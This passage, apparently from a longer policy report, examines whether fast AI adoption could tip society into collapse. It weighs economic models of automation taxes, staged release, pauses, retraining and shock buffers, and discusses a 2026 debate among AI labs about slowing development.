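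The public dispute was also about whether governments can improve the direction of AI. Axios quotes John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who objects that policymakers would be steering AI before they know what they are doing. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replies that the industry's present aim is to displace people and needs to change. Either could be right whether or not society has a tipping point. UVA Darden (2026) describes the statement as one contribution to an unsettled debate about pace, scale and consequences.

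Three conclusions about speed are easy to confuse here:

- *Speed raises costs.* This requires only that people and institutions take time to adjust. It has the best evidence, including the larger earnings losses of workers who lose their jobs when unemployment is high.
- *Speed can cause lasting harm.* This requires that people cannot fully make up for some of what they lose during the transition. Workers who never return to their former earnings are an example. The harm can grow smoothly with speed, as it does in Levy Yeyati's model.
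- *Speed causes tipping.* This requires a basin boundary that society would cross under fast change but not under slow change of the same size. The case for it depends on the claims with the weakest evidence, that the shift creates basin instability and exceeds the critical rate.

Warnings about a closing window for action usually support the claim that acting late costs more. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), for instance, deeper automation makes wealth concentrate faster and leaves less time in which intervention is cheap, but this result doesn't depend on a point of no return. The simulation also varied how deep automation goes, not how fast it arrives.

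The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether there is a critical rate. If faster change only does more harm, any slowdown helps somewhat. If there is a critical rate, a small slowdown can prevent the whole collapse when the pace of change is just above that rate, but may achieve very little when it is far above.

### The parallel argument from shocks

Society could also tip when change is slower than the critical rate, if the change leaves it close to a basin boundary and a shock pushes it across. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of this, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This argument assumes a second stable state, a shrinking distance to the boundary and large enough shocks. It doesn't depend on basin instability or a critical rate, the two weakest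 premises of the argument from speed.

The models that count against basin instability support this argument. In the example from Banerjee and Wang's model, a fall in κ from 0.30 to 0.28 cannot tip the economy by itself, but it raises the boundary from 39 to 87 percent of firms. A shock that made 13 percent of firms automate at once would then be enough to tip the economy, whereas before the fall it would have taken more than 61 percent. Better AI similarly narrows the margin for skilled people in Battu's model.

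Weaker margins and stronger shocks also add to each other's effects. In the noisy sliding landscape from earlier, drift at a quarter of the critical speed makes escape about 93 times as frequent. Doubling the noise intensity from 0.1 to 0.2 without drift makes escape about 790 times as frequent, and combining the two makes it about 7,000 times as frequent.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured society's margin. The evidence that AI adds disturbances is also clear only for software flaws, not for shocks that hit many firms at once. The argument would be stronger if recovery from shocks of similar size took longer and longer as AI use grew. If recovery stayed as fast as before, the margin would probably not be shrinking much.

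Even if the argument is right, it is only partly about speed. In the two models just mentioned, the margin shrinks because AI becomes more capable or more widely used, and it shrinks just as much if that happens slowly. A slow transition may even leave society exposed for longer. Speed makes matters worse when institutions lag behind, or when one shock arrives before they have recovered from the last. The final shock doesn't have to involve AI, since a war or a pandemic could push a weakened society across the same boundary.

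## Slowing change, speeding adjustment and absorbing shocks

A policy can alter the speed of the driver, its final level, the adaptation rate, the width of the basin or the noise. The models covered so far suggest what each can achieve:

| Quantity | Policies that change it | What it achieves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the driver | Temporary taxes on automation, pauses, staged release | Keeps the lag small | The driver ends up past a static threshold anyway |
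| Final level of the driver | Lasting limits on some uses | Makes a small enough shift safe at any speed | The limit does not hold, or costs more than the harm |
| Adaptation rate | Retraining, faster rule-making | Allows faster change for the same lag | Some steps, such as hearings and votes, stay slow |
| Width of the basin | Capital buffers, practice without AI | Lets the system survive larger shocks | AI narrows the basin faster than the policy widens it |
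| Noise | Trading halts, a wider choice of suppliers | Makes escape rarer | The danger comes from a single very large shock |

Whether it is best to slow change, speed adjustment or absorb shocks depends on the mechanism. In Banerjee and Wang's local economy, slower progress only delays the point at which every firm automates, but a subsidy would prevent it if it kept the advantage of human teams above the static threshold. In the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, doubling the adaptation rate reduces the mismatch under steady change as much as halving the speed of change does, without delaying the benefits of AI.

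The benefit of absorbing shocks depends largely on how common large shocks are. In the fixed landscape with μ = 1 and Gaussian noise of intensity 0.1, making every shock a tenth smaller makes the mean wait before escape about 23 times as long. Under heavy-tailed noise with an exponent of 1.75, the same reduction makes the wait only about 20 percent longer.

### Taxing automation for a while

Economists have studied deliberately slowing technological change mainly as a way to protect displaced workers. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask whether a government should slow the use of a technology that makes everyone better off in the long run. In their model, a machine becomes able to do certain jobs at a cost that falls over time, and wages in those jobs fall with it. Workers can move to other jobs only at a limited rate. A tax on the machine raises the wages of workers still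 in the affected jobs, and the need for it fades as they leave.

Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s. They estimated that only 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other work each year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for half of them to move, ignoring retirements. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade, phased out afterwards. These workers lost the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime welfare without the tax, and would have lost nothing or gained up to 1 percent with it.

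Such a tax helps less when the damage is larger. Chinese imports reduced the welfare of the most exposed American workers by 9.5 to 12 percent, and the best temporary tariff would have lowered that loss only to somewhat below 9 percent.

The same approach applies to reforms. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years, starting in 1990. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. Colombia's speed would have been right if 20 percent of workers had changed industries each year, but about 3 percent did.

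None of this is an argument for slower technical progress. Suppose a machine does an hour's work for $20, so a worker competing with it also earns $20. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises both figures to $22, and the government collects $2 per machine-hour, which it can return to people. If slower progress means the machine costs $22 to run without the tax, the worker earns the same $22, but the extra $2 pays for resources that the economy could have used elsewhere. Lehr and Restrepo prove that faster progress always raises welfare if the best taxes are in place. In both American cases, they estimate no gain from slower progress even without the taxes.

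*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason for slowing automation that does not depend on a preference for equality. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they find new work and would like to borrow until then, but lenders often refuse. Money during the transition is therefore worth more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms use that rate to decide how much to automate, so they automate too fast.

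In their calibrated model, the best policy increases the time in which automation gets halfway from 16 to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. The effects on welfare, measured as a percentage of consumption, are modest:

| Group | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
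| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society overall | +0.20% |

The overall gain is also sensitive to the model's details. In an earlier working paper by Beraja and Zorzi, it was 4 percent, twenty times as much.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, also favour a temporary tax on robots, lasting only while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still in the labour force.

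If governments could identify displaced workers, paying them directly would be better than taxing machines, but identifying them is hard in practice. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the US programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of earnings lost to trade. A wage supplement equivalent to Beraja and Zorzi's tax would be about $20,000 per worker whose job is automated.

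These models have no second stable state, so their case for slowing down does not depend on tipping or on knowing a critical rate.

### Going slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. But if disaster does strike, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back. It is therefore best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence in its safety grows.

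Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. Half of the adopting sectors are then unable to abandon the technology, and it does damage worth one to five times what those sectors produce with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of danger has fallen to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

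In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with capability, so such a technology can do more harm. Delaying it also sacrifices less, because most of its benefits lie far in the future. Under their formula, its adoption should start earlier, around year 9 compared with around year 18 for the slower-improving technology, but take much longer to complete. The result reverses for sectors in which the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

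Firms will adopt a technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on use can correct this, but a single rate for all sectors cannot change the order in which they adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a regulatory sandbox, a form of staged release in which low-risk sectors may use the technology at once and high-risk sectors have to wait.

The argument depends on people learning about harm over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm becomes visible only through use, so people learn nothing about it by waiting.

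Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society can learn from use and reverse adoption, full adoption at once is best up to about 39 percent under his payoff equations, because the information is worth the risk of one bad period. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at once is best only below about 15 percent, and at 25 percent it is best to start with half of full adoption.

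So the disagreement is about two facts that differ from one use of AI to another. Laboratories can test an unreleased model to see whether it helps people build weapons, but a slow loss of skill among doctors or students shows up only after they have used AI for a long time. For harms like this loss of skill, it is sensible to limit use to places that can still go back to working without AI, and to measure the effects carefully.

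### What delay costs and faster adjustment saves

Slower adoption postpones the benefits as well as the harm. If adoption starts at 10 percent and follows the logistic curve, society loses the equivalent of 2.9 years of the full benefit when κ is halved from 0.8 to 0.4. For a technology that eventually raises output by 10 percent, the loss is 29 percent of one year's output, before discounting. With a medical technology, some patients would die before it reached them.

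Because of this cost, Levy Yeyati would expand retraining capacity first and then let adoption accelerate, rather than simply recommend a speed limit. In his model, the best speed is below the one that firms choose, but it rises with retraining capacity. In the earlier example with a fixed number of retraining places, a backlog forms when κ exceeds 0.4. Doubling the places raises this threshold to 0.8. If firms instead retrain a quarter of displaced workers themselves, the threshold rises to 0.53 without any new public places.

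Timing matters too, because a training centre that opens after job losses peak is too late for many of the people it was meant to help. Quality may be the harder problem, since the gains from the American programme that Hyman studied faded within a decade. Adding places to such a programme would shorten the queue but do little for workers' later careers.

Levy Yeyati's case for slowing down is weaker if new kinds of work appear quickly, and it depends on permanent exit from the labour force being much more costly than unemployment. Levy Yeyati cites the China shock as evidence of substantial permanent exit, but the later study of individual workers by Autor and colleagues found that most stayed in the labour market without fully regaining their earnings. The less permanent exit there is, the closer the best speed is to the speed firms choose.

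### Pauses and staged release

A pause can prevent tipping if it comes at the right moment. In the sliding landscape with μ = 1, a driver moving at a speed of 1.1 tips the system if the total shift is 10. If the driver stops halfway for slightly more than 0.11 units of time, less than a quarter of the relaxation time, the system does not tip. This short pause is enough because drift and pull almost cancel at that point. At a speed of 2 and a total shift of 5, the pause has to last about ten times as long. A pause before the change begins has no effect because the system is still at its equilibrium.

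If companies stop releasing models during the pause but keep improving them, and then release everything at once, they turn a gradual change into a jump. A jump can tip the same system that a slow drift over the same distance would not. Staged release avoids this by spreading the change over time, provided that companies wait for evidence from each stage before starting the next. A fixed timetable would slow the driver without showing anyone when to stop.

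### When a sudden ban does harm

Once people depend on a system, taking it away is also a large and fast change. A hospital that has relied on AI to read scans for ten years may have fewer radiologists, and they may be out of practice. If a government bans the system overnight, patients wait longer and doctors make more mistakes.

That would be harmful, but not necessarily return tipping, in which a system that could have coped with new conditions collapses because they are reversed too quickly. For this to be return tipping, the hospital would have to be able to keep using AI and also, with enough time to prepare, to work without it. The sudden ban would have to leave too few competent radiologists to both treat patients and train successors, so that the hospital never recovered. If the queues disappeared after two difficult years, the hospital would have adjusted slowly without tipping.

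In the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reversing a change too quickly can make an institution collapse. With an adaptation rate of 1, the institution can adapt to a slow change of 3 units in its environment. If a ban then reverses the whole change at once, the institution collapses, because it can survive a sudden change of only about 2.4 units in either direction. It survives if the same reversal is spread over 4 units of time. Nobody has fitted this model to a real institution, so it shows only that the danger is possible.

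Battu's model of skill supports the opposite advice. Ending AI use raises the skilled state and lowers the basin boundary, so for skill alone, a sudden end is at least as good as a gradual one. A ban could therefore help doctors' skills in the long run but harm their patients in the next few years. Announcing it in advance would reduce the harm to patients. Lehr and Restrepo make a similar point about economic reforms, which can do less damage if people have time to save and look for other work.

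### Cushioning shocks

A circuit breaker briefly stops trading after prices fall sharply. Two shocks that would tip a system if they came close together can be harmless if the system has time to recover between them. A halt provides that time if it lets buyers return before the next wave of selling, as the five-second halt in May 2010 seems to have done. It cannot help against a single shock large enough to push the system across the boundary. It also cannot help when the bad news is lasting, as it was for Chegg, because prices fall again when trading resumes. Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it starts.

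Capital buffers widen the basin by letting banks absorb larger losses without failing. A bank whose capital equals 10 percent of its assets remains solvent after losing 8 percent of them, while a bank with 6 percent does not. The stronger bank is also not forced into hurried asset sales that would pass losses on to others. But cloud companies are funding much of their AI investment with bonds, and bank capital does not directly protect pension funds and other investors from losses on the bonds they hold.

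Practice without AI protects against outages and makes a later withdrawal of AI less dangerous, but it is uncertain how much practice is enough. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, doing 20 percent of tasks without AI nearly doubled the skill that people kept. In Battu's example, the same rule would reduce AI use from 1 to 0.8, which is still above the static threshold of about 0.58. Skill would still disappear, but more slowly, and people would have to do about 42 percent of the work themselves to keep it. The parameters are illustrative, but the example suggests that a small amount of practice may delay the loss without preventing it.

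### The 2026 debate on slowing AI

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a plan for slowing down, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also asked for a waiver from US antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate.

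By December the proposals were more specific. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, lists Amodei's:

- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies
- a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one
- possibly, a government power to block training or releases.

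OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before they build more capable systems.

If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, a pause of two to three months between generations reduces the pace by 25 to 33 percent. The pause could give evaluators enough time to find dangerous behaviour, but it is far too short for a legislature that needs one to five years to pass and enforce a law, or for a worker who has to learn a new occupation.

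Supporters can argue that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any laboratory could in theory slow down at any time. But one that did would risk losing customers and investors to its rivals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. A common rule would remove that risk. Acemoglu and Lensman's model partly supports this argument, because firms in it that bear only some of the damage move too fast even when they understand the risk. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that AI companies might measure success as airlines do, by years without a crash.

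The most practical objection is that others will not slow down. Suppose the companies in an agreement are six months ahead of everyone else and halve their speed. The others catch up after a year and set the pace from then on, so the agreement delays the frontier by six months in total, equal to the companies' original lead. The delay would be longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders, or if their governments joined in. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, points to forces that still push for acceleration, and Huamani and Chan list foreign competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

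A second objection is that the companies would benefit from the rules they propose. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Audits and long assessments cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could keep a new competitor out of the market. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

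Chatbot subscribers took the competition objection to court. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, filed in September, alleging that the companies harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow AI development. The plaintiffs' best argument is that an agreement to improve products more slowly hurts buyers much as an agreement to raise prices does. They would still have to show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals may hold the same opinion and say so in public.

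Lehr and Restrepo's finding that slower progress brings no gain applies to a technology whose only harm is to displace workers. But the laboratories want more time mainly because a model might be dangerous in itself, and a tax on its use would not make it safe. The case for protecting displaced workers also gives little support to a pause in research, since governments can slow the use of AI at work, or help people adjust to it, while research continues.

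A government rule would avoid some of the legal difficulty, because companies could follow it without making a deal with each other. It would also bind domestic rivals that never volunteered to slow down, but not foreign ones. Sacks's objection would still apply if the largest companies wrote the rule.
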